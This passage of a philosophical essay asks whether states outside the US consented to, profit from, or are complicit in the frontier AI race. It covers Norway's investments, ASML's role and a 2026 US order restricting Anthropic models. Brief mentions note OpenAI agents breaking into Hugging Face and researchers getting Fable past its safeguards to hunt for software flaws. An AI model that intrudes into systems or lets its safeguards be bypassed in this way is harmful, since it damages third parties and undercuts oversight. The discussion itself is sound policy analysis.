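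So Merz can't plead that AI was thrust on Germany, because Germany sought it out. But Jones owed something because his neighbours had paid for the well and he hadn't, whereas German hospitals pay for the AI they use. A customer who has paid a well-digging firm has met his obligation to it, and his payment doesn't give the firm permission to dig under his house.

The official might answer that the real burden of the scheme is danger, and that Germany is a free rider because it wants the products while Americans bear that danger. But Germans already bear it too, since nobody can exempt them from it, and they are asking to reduce it for everyone, including Americans.

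Hart's principle also supports only the claims of those who have shown restraint, which is in short supply in a race. Suppose three developers agree to hold back each new model for testing, and a fourth uses the delay to get ahead. The fourth has benefited from the others' restraint without doing its share, so under Hart's principle it has acted wrongly and the other three have a complaint against it. But the principle gives a developer that held nothing back no grounds to demand patience from its customers.

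Klosko (1987), in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, gives the official more support than Simmons does, because he thinks some benefits create duties even in people who merely receive them. He noticed that Nozick's examples all involve things people could easily do without. He imagines a small territory whose neighbours have announced they will massacre its inhabitants. The inhabitants organise compulsory military service, but one of them would rather go about his business. This man never asked for protection, but he can't avoid receiving it, and Klosko thinks he obviously has a duty to serve.

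Klosko sets three conditions for a duty to arise. The benefit must be something everyone needs for an acceptable life, such as physical security. It must clearly be worth the burden it places on the community. The scheme must also distribute its benefits and burdens fairly. Even when these conditions hold, stronger moral claims can override the resulting duties.

AI fits these conditions badly at the moment. Klosko's argument is about goods that nobody can withhold from particular people, but Washington's order to Anthropic in June showed that a government can withhold frontier models from whole countries at short notice. Klosko says people take on duties for goods that can be withheld only when they actively pursue those goods, which brings us back to Jones and the well. If hospitals came to rely on AI so much that they could not function without it, AI might meet his test of necessity.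 The cost condition would still be hard to meet, because the benefits of AI do not obviously outweigh a serious risk of catastrophe when researchers cannot agree on the size of that risk.

Klosko considers a case uncomfortably close to the AI race, in which scientists could help everyone enormously if they were free to experiment on unwilling people. He doubts that the benefits would justify this in normal times, but thinks that people might have a duty to submit in a terrible plague. A defender of the race could therefore try to show that the world faces an emergency that only fast AI development can end. That would be a serious argument, but it wouldn't depend on which states had bought AI products.

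Even where Klosko's conditions hold, people have a duty to contribute but can still object to how the benefit is provided. A conscript may owe his country military service and still object to its storing ammunition next to a school.

Part of Klosko's view would help the official. He thinks that when a scheme supplies something indispensable, people may also be asked to help with things they could do without, as long as the whole package is fair and worth having, because the burdens are usually hard to separate. Someone could try to present frontier AI as such a package, with cyber defence as the indispensable part and the race as an unavoidable extra. So it matters whether we can have the cyber defence without the race.

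### Buying today's model and racing for the next

In December 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, protested against Google's trials of self-driving taxis on their streets. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, describe a family whose ten-year-old son had nearly been hit. His mother complained that nobody had asked them whether they wanted to be part of the beta test. Even if the family used Google's search engine every day, it would be strange for the company to tell her that she had therefore agreed to the taxis.

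Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that companies can wrong people by imposing risks on them even if no accident follows, because people's safety then depends on someone else's unchecked decision. They compare this with a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes but could change his mind at any time, and whom the slave has no way to stop. Being satisfied customers gives the family in Chandler no control over the trials, so it doesn't answer their complaint. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), writing about the ethical risks of AI, treat deciding about a risk, benefiting from it and being exposed to it as separate roles that the same party may or may not hold. Germany benefits from the race and is exposed to its dangers, but it does not decide how fast the racers go.

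For AI, the separation also has to be technically possible. The fullest plan for it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop dangerous advances while people keep using current AI.

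Their plan treats training a model, which takes an enormous amount of computing, differently from running an existing one. The coalition would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, so nobody could train another model on that scale, but people could keep using existing ones. Anyone with more than 16 top-end AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in monitored facilities, where inspectors would check whether the chips were running old models or training new ones. The coalition would also ban research aimed at more capable general models, but allow narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

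A hospital could keep using AI to read scans under this plan while the race stopped. Scher and colleagues admit that the plan would mean giving up benefits from more capable models, that it would cost the industry money, and that the political will for it does not exist. But the plan only has to be coherent to weaken the claim that wanting today's AI means accepting a race to build more capable models.

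Scher and colleagues point out a limit to separating training from use. If someone has already trained a model whose use can cause a catastrophe, a halt to training is too late, and governments would have to control use as well. The same would be true of a model that could do much of the work of AI research. The separation therefore gets weaker as models improve. OpenAI had already trained the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which suggests that some of the danger lies in existing systems.

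What a government asks for matters too. Someone who takes a medicine that came out of unethical experiments hasn't agreed to be a subject in the next ones, and the same goes for a ministry that uses a model whose makers skipped some checks. A ministry that presses its supplier to release the next model sooner is closer to asking for the experiments. Merz and von der Leyen's plea at the G7 went further than asking to keep what Germany already had, but they did not ask anyone to build faster. Had they done so, their complaint about hurry would have been much weaker. (Whether paying for the models helps to fund the race is a different question, about contributing to it.)

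Separating safety from the race would also leave some of the bystanders' claims unmet. Scher and colleagues would have an executive council control the agreement, and its first members would be the United States and China. Other states could join the coalition, and might face sanctions if they refused. A Kenyan might be much safer under this agreement but still have no say in it.

### Gold from a balloon

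The official might drop the claim that bystanders agreed and instead argue that they are better off. If the race leaves a country richer and healthier on balance, it is hard to see what the country has lost.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin devised an example that challenges this argument. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’* describes her example, in which a rich man called Wealthy wants to give away some of his money and can do so only by dropping gold bricks from a hot air balloon. A brick lands on a man called Unlucky and breaks his arm. Unlucky would not have got the gold otherwise, and it may well be worth more to him than an unbroken arm. Shiffrin thinks he can still demand damages.

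By contrast, hardly anyone thinks a rescuer owes damages for breaking a drowning man's arm while pulling him out of the water. Shiffrin explains the difference by saying that people may generally cause a lesser harm to prevent a greater one, but not merely to make someone better off. On her view, we may burn an unconscious man's arm if that is the only way to save his face from burning, but not to make his face extremely handsome. This explanation requires harm and benefit to be different kinds of thing, so that a large enough benefit doesn't cancel a harm.

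If Shiffrin is right, Unlucky can spend the gold without forgiving the broken arm, and a country can use AI without forgiving the danger. Her rule also applies when the chance of hitting someone is very low.

The course notes raise several objections. Dropping gold from a balloon could kill someone, and that danger may explain our disapproval better than any general difference between harm and benefit. The rescued man would also have agreed if anyone could have asked him, while Unlucky might not have. Shiffrin replies that the cases would still differ even if both men were equally likely to agree. Her argument also leads her to conclude that almost all parents owe their children damages for the burdens of being alive, so some readers will decide that one of its premises must be wrong.

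The worry about killing someone is a problem for Shiffrin's general theory, but it doesn't help the racers, because the danger they impose is also a danger of death. Their best answer is that they are rescuers. AI might find cures for diseases that kill millions, and preventing those deaths is much more like pulling someone from the water than like dropping gold on him. This is plausible for medicine but less plausible for cyber defence, since the same models could help the attackers, and the racers don't get full credit for selling protection against a danger they helped create.

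### When the expected benefit is large enough

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) starts from the fact that nobody can avoid imposing some risk on strangers. He notes that crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, and that nobody should worry about it. The question is how high the chance has to be before it matters.

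Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether he should jump a rising drawbridge. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would obviously say no. AI companies offer far larger benefits than five minutes, but they are risking eight billion lives, and unlike the driver they haven't asked. If a new model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000. Häggström takes this figure seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to well-known paradoxes.

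The clearest reply on the other side comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argues that many other things threaten humanity and that AI's chance of saving us from them is worth the gamble. Häggström reports that Aaronson calls the highest risk of extinction a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2%. If AI would prevent other catastrophes, Aaronson also has an answer to Shiffrin, since he is proposing a rescue.

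Using this against bystanders has two weaknesses. First, Aaronson's 2% is his threshold for halting AI development altogether. A bystander can agree that the world shouldn't give up on AI and still object to the extra danger from hurrying, because a slower path might deliver most of the same rescue. Second, the threshold is one person's. Häggström says his own is well below the present level of risk, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages. He also warns against applying 2% to each model separately, because with a 2% chance of extinction from every release, we would probably be dead by the 35th.

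Moreover, Germans buying AI subscriptions doesn't affect whether Aaronson is right. If he is, the benefits justify the risk to everyone, including people in a country that has never bought any AI.

Häggström suggests collective democratic consent rather than asking everyone individually. Doctors need the informed consent of each patient, but if each person on Earth could veto any project that affected them, large projects would stop. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that if people could not opt out, it would be wrong to call the arrangement informed consent. Collective consent would need well-informed voters and elections in which AI risk was a central issue, and Häggström says we have neither at present. Even if the United States held such an election, Germans and Kenyans could not vote in it.

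### An illustrative calculation

The figures here are invented and only illustrate how to compare gains and risks. Suppose AI is worth €500 a year to the average resident of a bystander state, but €400 of this would have come anyway if developers had taken their time, so the race adds €100. Suppose also that the resident would accept an extra one-in-100,000 chance of dying this year in exchange for €50. At that rate, any small added risk costs him €5 million multiplied by the added chance of death.

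| Added chance of death per year | Cost of the risk | Balance, counting the whole €500 | Balance, counting only the race's €100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | €5 | €495 gain | €95 gain |
| 1 in 20,000 | €250 | €250 gain | €150 loss |
| 1 in 5,000 | €1,000 | €500 loss | €900 loss |

At an annual risk of one in 20,000, someone who credits the race with all of AI's benefits would conclude that the resident gains €250 a year. But he would have had €400 of those benefits without the race, so the race leaves him €150 a year worse off. He can sensibly keep buying AI while objecting to the race, because buying gets him the benefits and refusing wouldn't remove the risk. On these figures, the race breaks even for him at a risk of one in 50,000 a year.

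The calculation depends on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows. The price of risk is also unreliable for large dangers, since few people would accept certain death for €5 million. Averages hide how the deaths would occur. In a country of 80 million, a yearly risk of one in 20,000 means 4,000 expected deaths a year, but any deaths would most likely come in a single catastrophe that killed almost everyone. The chance of that happening within 40 years would be about one in 500.

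The figures would also differ between countries. If hurry brings a resident of a poorer state only €4 a year, his break-even point is one in 1.25 million, assuming we value his life at the same €5 million. We could raise his break-even point by valuing his life at less, since he would accept less money for the same danger, but that would imply that others may expose him to more risk because he is poor.

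If the true risk is one in a million, the resident of the richer state gains a net €95 each year, and his government would struggle to argue that the race leaves him worse off. It could still complain that nobody had consulted him, and that the people selling the models were the most confident in the low figure.

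## Buying, investing and supplying as contributions to the race

Germany may not have agreed to the race, but its hospitals and firms help pay for it. Developers spend their customers' money on the next model, whatever the customers intended, so a critic can make this point without claiming that buying the software implies consent to the race. Investors, hosts of data centres and makers of equipment contribute too. The critic's charge is complicity, the same charge Cohen's bank robber makes when he asks about the safe.

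The robber isn't denying the robbery when he asks his question. Complicity requires a wrong, so an American official who accuses Germany of complicity in the race seems to concede that the race is wrong. He can avoid this by saying that if the race is as bad as Germany thinks, Germany shouldn't be paying for it. A peace campaigner in Berlin who already thinks the race is wrong could make the same accusation unconditionally.

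### What bystander states put in

Anthropic's planned public share sale has produced unusually good figures on where a frontier developer's money comes from. Its revenue in 2025 was almost $4.6 billion, and Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that the United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of sales. Customers elsewhere therefore paid at least $1.5 billion, and probably few of them were in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer its models.

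People outside the United States account for a much larger share of Anthropic's users than of its revenue. The company said that nearly 80% of consumer use of its Claude models came from outside the country (*Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US*, Business Standard, 2025). But subscriptions brought in only $789 million in 2025, against about $3.8 billion from customers who pay by usage.

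Some bystander states have invested directly in the developers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has put money into OpenAI and Anthropic, and GIC, which manages Singapore's reserves, has invested in Anthropic. Both governments signed the Call.

Norway's oil fund, the world's largest state-owned investment fund, invests mostly in listed shares. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Government Pension Fund Global Half-year report 2026* (2026) puts the fund's value at 22,683 billion kroner at the end of June, or about $2.3 trillion. Shares made up 72.1% of that, and technology companies accounted for 32.2% of the shares. According to Business Today's *Norway Wealth Fund Posts Record US$184 Billion Profit In First Half* (2026), the fund owned 1.28% of the chip designer Nvidia, worth $62 billion, 1.27% of Microsoft, 1.17% of Google's parent company Alphabet, and 1.7% of TSMC, the Taiwanese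 company that makes Nvidia's chips.

Norway also hosts AI infrastructure. The British company Nscale is building a 230-megawatt data centre near Narvik, north of the Arctic Circle, and will rent more than 30,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips there to Microsoft from 2027, as ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* reports. OpenAI had planned to rent computing at the site directly and now expects to get it through Microsoft. The Norwegian company Aker is Nscale's largest shareholder.

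The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea supply things that developers would find much harder to replace. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Taiwan's TSMC uses these machines to manufacture nearly all the advanced AI chips that American companies design. Those chips also need stacks of very fast memory, which comes mostly from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung. The Netherlands signed the Call, but Taiwan and South Korea were not on the launch list.

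### Two ways of judging a contribution

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. They argue that people are complicit only if their contribution could have made a difference to whether the wrong happened. How much blame they deserve then depends on how bad the wrong is, how freely and knowingly they acted, how much their contribution mattered, and how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

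Lepora and Goodin also think complicity is sometimes the right choice. After the 1994 Rwandan genocide, aid workers fed refugees in camps controlled by men who had taken part in the killing, even though they knew some of the aid strengthened those men. The aid workers could have avoided complicity by leaving, but the refugees would have gone hungry.

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it, whether or not their own part changes the result. He discusses the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, in which so many Allied planes took part that no one crew made a noticeable difference to the firestorm. If people were responsible only for the difference they made, nobody in the planes would be responsible for what they did together. Kutz thinks each airman is accountable because he meant to do his part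 in the raid.

A German hospital that buys a model to read scans bears little blame on either account. Its payments make a tiny difference to the developer, and its doctors don't mean to do their part in a race, since they would be just as happy if their supplier had no rivals.

How much an investor contributes to the race depends on what it buys. When Norway's fund buys Nvidia shares on the stock market, the money goes to the previous owner, not to Nvidia. The fund also owns shares in Microsoft and Alphabet, so it has little reason to care which of them wins. Kutz thinks shareholders can be accountable for harm their company does, but a fund that owns a little of almost everything takes part in the race only in a weak sense. A fund that buys new shares in a single developer, as GIC did, gives that developer money to train models and wants it to do well against its rivals. Both accounts treat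 that as a more serious contribution.

ASML's contribution is by far the largest on Lepora and Goodin's measure, because chipmakers cannot buy these machines from anyone else. It's less clear how Kutz's account applies. ASML means to do its part in making faster chips, and it plans new machines years ahead with the companies that will use them. But it would sell the machines for phones and cars even if nobody were racing to build superintelligence. Its engineers are probably more like people who built both bombers and airliners than like the bomber crews.

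### What Norway could change by withdrawing

Five days before Prime Minister Støre launched the Call, Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) quoted him saying that the government would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products. Two weeks earlier, a builder had announced contracts for 100 megawatts of the Narvik data centre, due for completion in 2027 (Fenstad, 2026, *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*).

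The calculations below give a rough estimate of how much the race would slow if Norway accepted the charge of complicity and stopped buying from, investing in and supplying the AI industry. They rest partly on guesses.

If the fund sold its Nvidia shares, other investors would buy them, and Nvidia would lose no revenue. The share price might fall by about 1.3%, if selling 1% of a company lowers its price by 1%, which is a guess. A lower price mainly hurts companies that are issuing new shares. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the company's public filing. If it had raised all of it at prices 1.3% lower, it would have received $1.8 billion less. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, report that it still had about $132 billion in cash and easily sold investments.

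The fund may soon own part of Anthropic as well. On average, it holds about 1.5% of the world's listed companies, so if Anthropic lists at the $2 trillion valuation it is seeking and the fund buys its usual share, Norwegians will own about $30 billion of a frontier developer.

If Norway refused to host the chips at Narvik, Microsoft would look for somewhere else to put them. More than 800 data-centre projects are under construction around the world, according to Infobae's *Cómo un remoto pueblo del Ártico se transformó en epicentro mundial* (2026), which draws on TIME's reporting. Nscale's power contracts cost 3 to 4 US cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with a European average of 10. A 230-megawatt site uses about 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so moving it to an average European site would add about $130 million to the annual power bill. Microsoft could presumably afford this, since its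 earlier deal for computing at Narvik was worth $6.2 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity*.

Perhaps the chips couldn't be moved, because electricity connections are scarce everywhere. Anthropic had contracted for 3.5 gigawatts of computing by early 2026. If a developer of that size lost 230 megawatts and couldn't replace them, its computing capacity would fall by 6.6%. If that capacity was doubling every year, the loss would set it back about five weeks.

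A single country's customers matter even less. Norway produces less than 1% of the world's economic output outside the United States and China. Even if it accounted for 1% of Anthropic's foreign sales, that would be about a three-hundredth of the company's revenue. Anthropic's sales grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi, and at that rate the company would make up the loss in less than a day. If every foreign customer left at once, its American sales would take a little over three months to fill the gap. The damage would be much greater than a three-month setback, since investors are paying for the sales they expect the company to make worldwide, but no single bystander state could cause it.

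The largest thing Norway could withhold is power it hasn't yet supplied. Fenstad reports that Nscale has applied for a gigawatt for a data centre at Helgeland and another 140 megawatts elsewhere. Together they would be five times the size of Narvik. Norway has only about a gigawatt of spare power, and the company is waiting in a queue run by Statnett, the state-owned grid operator. Refusing these applications would be easier than closing a site that already has a tenant.

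Norway can fairly say that its withdrawal would barely slow anyone down, but it should be careful with this defence because the racers use it too. thezvi concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down alone, on the grounds that pacing does no good unless the whole industry does it. If "someone else would do it anyway" excuses Norway's shares, it also partly excuses Anthropic's models. Kutz would reject the excuse in both cases. Lepora and Goodin can at least say that the two cases differ in degree, since a leading developer that stopped would change much more than a shareholder that sold.

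### What follows if Norway is complicit

The obvious conclusion is that Norway should stop investing in AI developers. It already applies something like Kutz's principle to nuclear weapons. MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny* reports that the fund refuses to own companies that make key parts for these weapons, including Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The refusal hasn't stopped either company from making the parts, and nobody in Oslo can have expected it to, but Norwegians didn't want to own a share of the work. Støre himself compares AI developers to arms makers who are losing control, so it's reasonable to ask why his government treats their shares differently.

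In November 2025 Norway's parliament moved in the opposite direction and suspended the fund's ethical exclusions for about a year. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, argued that the existing rules might eventually bar the fund from the world's largest companies. Seven of them, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, made up 16% of the fund's shares, according to HotNews.ro's *Mutare șoc a Norvegiei, care suspendă regulile de investiții etice*. The fund pays for a quarter of Norway's public spending. The vote shows how much Norway thinks it would lose by selling, but it did not endorse the race, because the rules cover matters such as abuses in war, not the danger of racing. A commission was due to report on the rules in October 2026, and the government plans to publish its own proposals in spring 2027.

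The duty to sell is weak on Lepora and Goodin's account, because selling costs Norway a lot and helps almost nobody. A duty to bear part of the cost of the danger seems much stronger. Technology shares returned 25.3% in the first half of 2026. By the fund's figures, they earned it about $100 billion, a little over half of its gains on shares and roughly $18,000 for every Norwegian. Some of that $100 billion has nothing to do with AI, and the gains could vanish. But 1% of it would be $1 billion, which Norway could spend on independent testing of models or on giving poorer countries the expertise to do their own, as the Call requests. This would do more for people in Kenya than selling the shares to someone else.

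The same reasoning reduces what Norway could claim for itself. If Google had to compensate the victims of an AI accident, Norwegians would bear about 1.17% of the cost through the fund. It would also seem odd to compensate a state that had made a lot of money from the race before states that had made nothing.

Complicity could also weaken Norway's standing to blame the racers. If Todd is right that standing depends on commitment, the shares are only evidence of how committed Norway is, and the evidence is mixed. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that when Norway chairs digital cooperation between the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027, it plans to make the safety of frontier AI its main priority and to follow up the Call. Three days after that article appeared, Norway signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway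 Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two governments agreed to explore hosting more computing and developing military AI together, and to share methods for testing advanced models.

A government with this record can still condemn the race if it includes itself in the criticism. Støre's remark about the arms companies roughly did this, since he faulted governments, including his own, for not stepping in. But Norway can't decently speak as though it had no part in the business.

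The most serious possible consequence of contributing to the race is a weaker right to be safe, and an English case gives this some support. Two men stole some ladders and fled in a van, one driving and the other hanging on at the back to hold the ladders. The man at the back fell off and was seriously injured. In 2013 the Court of Appeal refused him damages from the driver, because fast and dangerous driving was a foreseeable part of the getaway they had both joined. A critic could say that a country that helps to fund a reckless race has no better complaint than the injured thief when the race harms it.

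But the thief lost a claim for damages against his partner. The court did not hold that the driver had been entitled to drive that way, and any pedestrian he hit could have sued. The two men also shared a plan, unlike a hospital and its software supplier, or a fund and the many companies in which it holds small stakes. ASML and the labs come closer, but their shared plan is to make good chips. Even there, the argument applies only to the people who joined in. Most Norwegians had no say in what the fund buys, and many are children.

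The racers also can't limit the danger to countries that invest in AI. Even if the safety of Norwegians counted for nothing because of their shares, the racers would still owe Kenyans the same caution.

### Whether a stake buys influence

Norway could reply that it does more good as an owner and a host than it would as an outsider. Lepora and Goodin's example of aid workers makes this a reasonable argument, but only if Norway actually uses its influence to do that good.

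The fund voted at 6,899 shareholder meetings in the first half of 2026, and Hindustan Times' *World's largest sovereign wealth fund loses $30 billion in Q3* (2026) repeats CNBC's view that the fund's large technology stakes give it significant voting power. But it owns only 1.28% of Nvidia, and its managers complain in Norges Bank Investment Management's *GPFG half year results 2026* (2026) that shareholders' rights are getting weaker around the world, with fewer votes and less opportunity to hold boards to account. Anthropic will be harder still to influence, because its founders will hold a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters.

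There is also little sign that the fund uses its influence for this purpose. Its staff held 2,058 meetings with companies in the first half of the year and raised governance or sustainability at 43% of them. They asked most often about capital management, climate change and how companies treat their workers.

Sometimes the influence runs the other way. MyJoyOnline reports that the US government protested when the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar, whose bulldozers the Israeli authorities use in Gaza and the West Bank. Norway's parliament suspended the exclusions weeks later. The Norwegian government denied that fear of upsetting the United States, where the fund holds more than half of its assets, influenced the decision.

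Hosting probably gives Norway more of a say than owning shares does. The chips at Narvik are in Norway and subject to its law, so Norway could require inspections of what they are running, much as the plan by Scher and colleagues would do everywhere. A tenant who disliked the inspections could move to one of the other 800 sites, so this would work better if several hosts did it together. But if the chips do the same work wherever they are, there is some advantage in having them where a worried government can inspect them.

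The suppliers have the most influence. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, which shows that a country of 18 million people can withhold something a superpower badly wants. It could in principle attach conditions to sales everywhere, such as requiring that chips made with the machines go only to data centres that accept inspection. But machines already in Taiwan would keep running for as long as ASML serviced them, so a ban on new sales would slow the next generation of chips but not the current one. Washington also has some control over the machines, because their light source comes from California. And so far the Dutch have used their power in line with American wishes, to slow China but not the United States. On Lepora and Goodin's measure, supplying these machines makes the Netherlands more deeply involved in the race than Norway or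 Germany, but it also gives the Netherlands a better chance than either of them to influence it.

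## Whether states could refuse to take part

The Dutch government could hinder the racers by stopping ASML from selling its chipmaking machines, but Kenya has nothing comparable to withhold. If a Kenyan minister were told that her country accepted the race by buying AI, or helped to pay for it, she might reply that Kenya had no real choice. People usually accept this reply when they believe it. For example, a cashier who empties the till for an armed robber hasn't given the money freely, and people don't call her an accomplice.

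The cashier faced a threat, whereas the minister may only mean that Kenya depends on American suppliers, or that doing without them would cost a lot. A diabetic depends on the companies that make insulin even if none of them has ever threatened her. A banker who stays in a job he dislikes because he would otherwise have to sell his boat can't use either a threat or dependence as an excuse.

### What counts as a threat

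Robert Nozick's 1969 essay shaped the modern debate about coercion. On his account, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, one party coerces another when it announces a bad consequence for some action, and the other believes it and gives up the action at least partly to avoid the consequence. An unsuccessful threat therefore isn't coercion. Some philosophers disagree, because whether a threat succeeds may depend on the victim's mood.

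On 27 June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, which fell mainly on American technology companies, and promised to announce a tariff within a week. Two days later Canada said it would drop the tax. In August Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against any country whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. Neither threat was about the AI race, but a government that wanted to make American developers submit to inspections would have reason to expect a similar threat.

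Ordinary offers have the same form as threats. A travel agent says that you will get no holiday unless you pay, and a robber says that you will get hurt unless you pay. If you refuse, only the robber would leave you worse off than you would otherwise be. Philosophers call the situation they compare against the baseline, and it isn't always obvious which one to use. Nozick imagines an owner who beats his slave every morning and says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with a usual morning, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat the slave. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, so he counted it as a threat.

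Another of Nozick's cases, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, is closer to AI. A drug dealer tells an addicted regular that he will stop selling to him unless the customer assaults someone. The addict has no right to the drugs, but he usually gets them and wants to keep getting them, so by Nozick's rule the dealer is threatening him. If Washington told Germany that it would lose the newest American models unless it stopped asking for independent testing, that would also be a threat by Nozick's rule, since Germany normally has access and wants to keep it.

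Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is the usual starting point for later work, sets a harder test. He asks whether carrying out the proposal would leave Germany worse off than it ought to be, usually by violating its rights, and whether Germany has any reasonable choice but to give in. A contract or a treaty might entitle Germany to the models. Without one, Wertheimer would probably see only hard bargaining. Kiener's *Coercion* describes a middle position, on which a proposal can be illegitimate because it ties a permissible act to an improper demand. Reporting a crime is permissible, but threatening to report it unless the criminal enrols in a drug trial is blackmail. Washington may be free to keep its models at home, but using them to silence a complaint about safety looks a lot like blackmail.

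### Having no acceptable alternative

A choice can be forced even if nobody makes a threat. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti imagines Daisy, who lives in a city surrounded by desert. She wants to leave and nobody would stop her, but she would die on the way, so she stays. In Olsaretti's view, Daisy is free to leave but doesn't stay voluntarily, because she stays only for lack of an acceptable alternative. The standard of what is acceptable is objective. *The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn 2008) gives the example of a man at a party who chooses champagne voluntarily, even though he thinks no other drink is acceptable. Olsaretti's example of an unacceptable option is going without necessities such as food or shelter.

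Colburn adds that an option is unacceptable only if it is bad enough on its own, not just because another is so good that refusing it would be irrational. So even if AI made Germany so much richer that refusing it would be foolish, Germany would still be buying it voluntarily. German doctors read scans without AI for decades, and going back to that would be expensive but not unacceptable.

Whether a choice is voluntary also depends on the chooser's reasons. Colburn describes two bank managers who meet the same robber. Hilda opens the safe because she thinks his gun is loaded, so she acts non-voluntarily even though it is empty. Grace, who has heard that the gun is empty, opens the safe because she dislikes her employers. She acts voluntarily, even though the gun is loaded this time. Merz seems more like Grace. Germany may have had no acceptable alternative to American models for some purposes,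 but at the G7 he asked for access as something every country should enjoy, so it doesn't sound as though he would have refused it if he could.

Cyber defence is the most likely case of a state really needing AI. If attackers use frontier models to break into power grids and hospitals, a government without comparable tools may be unable to keep them running. Buying those tools would then resemble Daisy's decision to stay in the city.

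Even so, selling to someone who has no alternative isn't necessarily wrong. Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, recounts an exchange about a traveller lost in the desert. Gordon Barnes points out that a guide who lets the traveller follow him out does no injustice, although the traveller has no other way to survive. Olsaretti agrees, but says it would be unjust to demand ten years' work at subsistence wages in return, because the guide would then be using the traveller's need to force a bad choice on him. Bornschein replies that the guide didn't get anyone lost. But AI developers who sell protection against attacks that their own models make easier are partly responsible for their customers' need.

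Bornschein also points out that if contracts made for lack of an alternative don't bind, as Olsaretti holds, very poor people can't make binding contracts and nobody will lend to them. A small state should be wary of claiming that all its AI purchases are forced, because it would also be telling its suppliers that it can't be held to any agreement.

### What Washington did in 2026

The United States and China have a large share of the world's computing power, top AI researchers and AI investment, according to Winter-Levy (2026) in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*. Hosting chips doesn't give a state much independence from either country. For example, Microsoft will use the chips at Narvik, Norway.

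The events of June showed what this dependence means in practice. Winter-Levy recalls that Anthropic had just extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that an American official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

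The US government was worried that users could get round Fable's safeguards. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* traces the order to Amazon researchers who had found a way to make Fable hunt for software flaws. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws. It also said that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process. The government relaxed the order towards the end of June so that trusted American organisations could use Mythos, and lifted most of the rest soon afterwards. *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (Moon, 2026) reports that access began to return on 1 July. According to ITPro, Anthropic was then still working to offer Mythos to more partners, and hoped to include some abroad.

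Bystander states can take two different lessons from this. The signatories of the Call want someone to check models and stop dangerous ones, and the US government had just done something similar. But it had consulted none of them, and the first customers to regain access to Mythos were American.

Winter-Levy adds that Washington barred OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6 in the same month and later lifted the restriction, although he also describes the episode more cautiously as apparent strong-arming. By 18 July, Constantin (2026) had reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration dictated which companies could use new models from both developers. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the government had still not published its rules for frontier models,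 and that outsiders did not know whether the rules stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

None of this was a threat in Nozick's sense, because the June order set no condition that Germany or Kenya could have met to get the models back. The order showed that they were dependent and made any future threat easier to believe. It also showed the limits of their dependence, since it lasted less than three weeks and left all of Anthropic's other models running. Fable had come out only days before, so no hospital could have come to rely on it.

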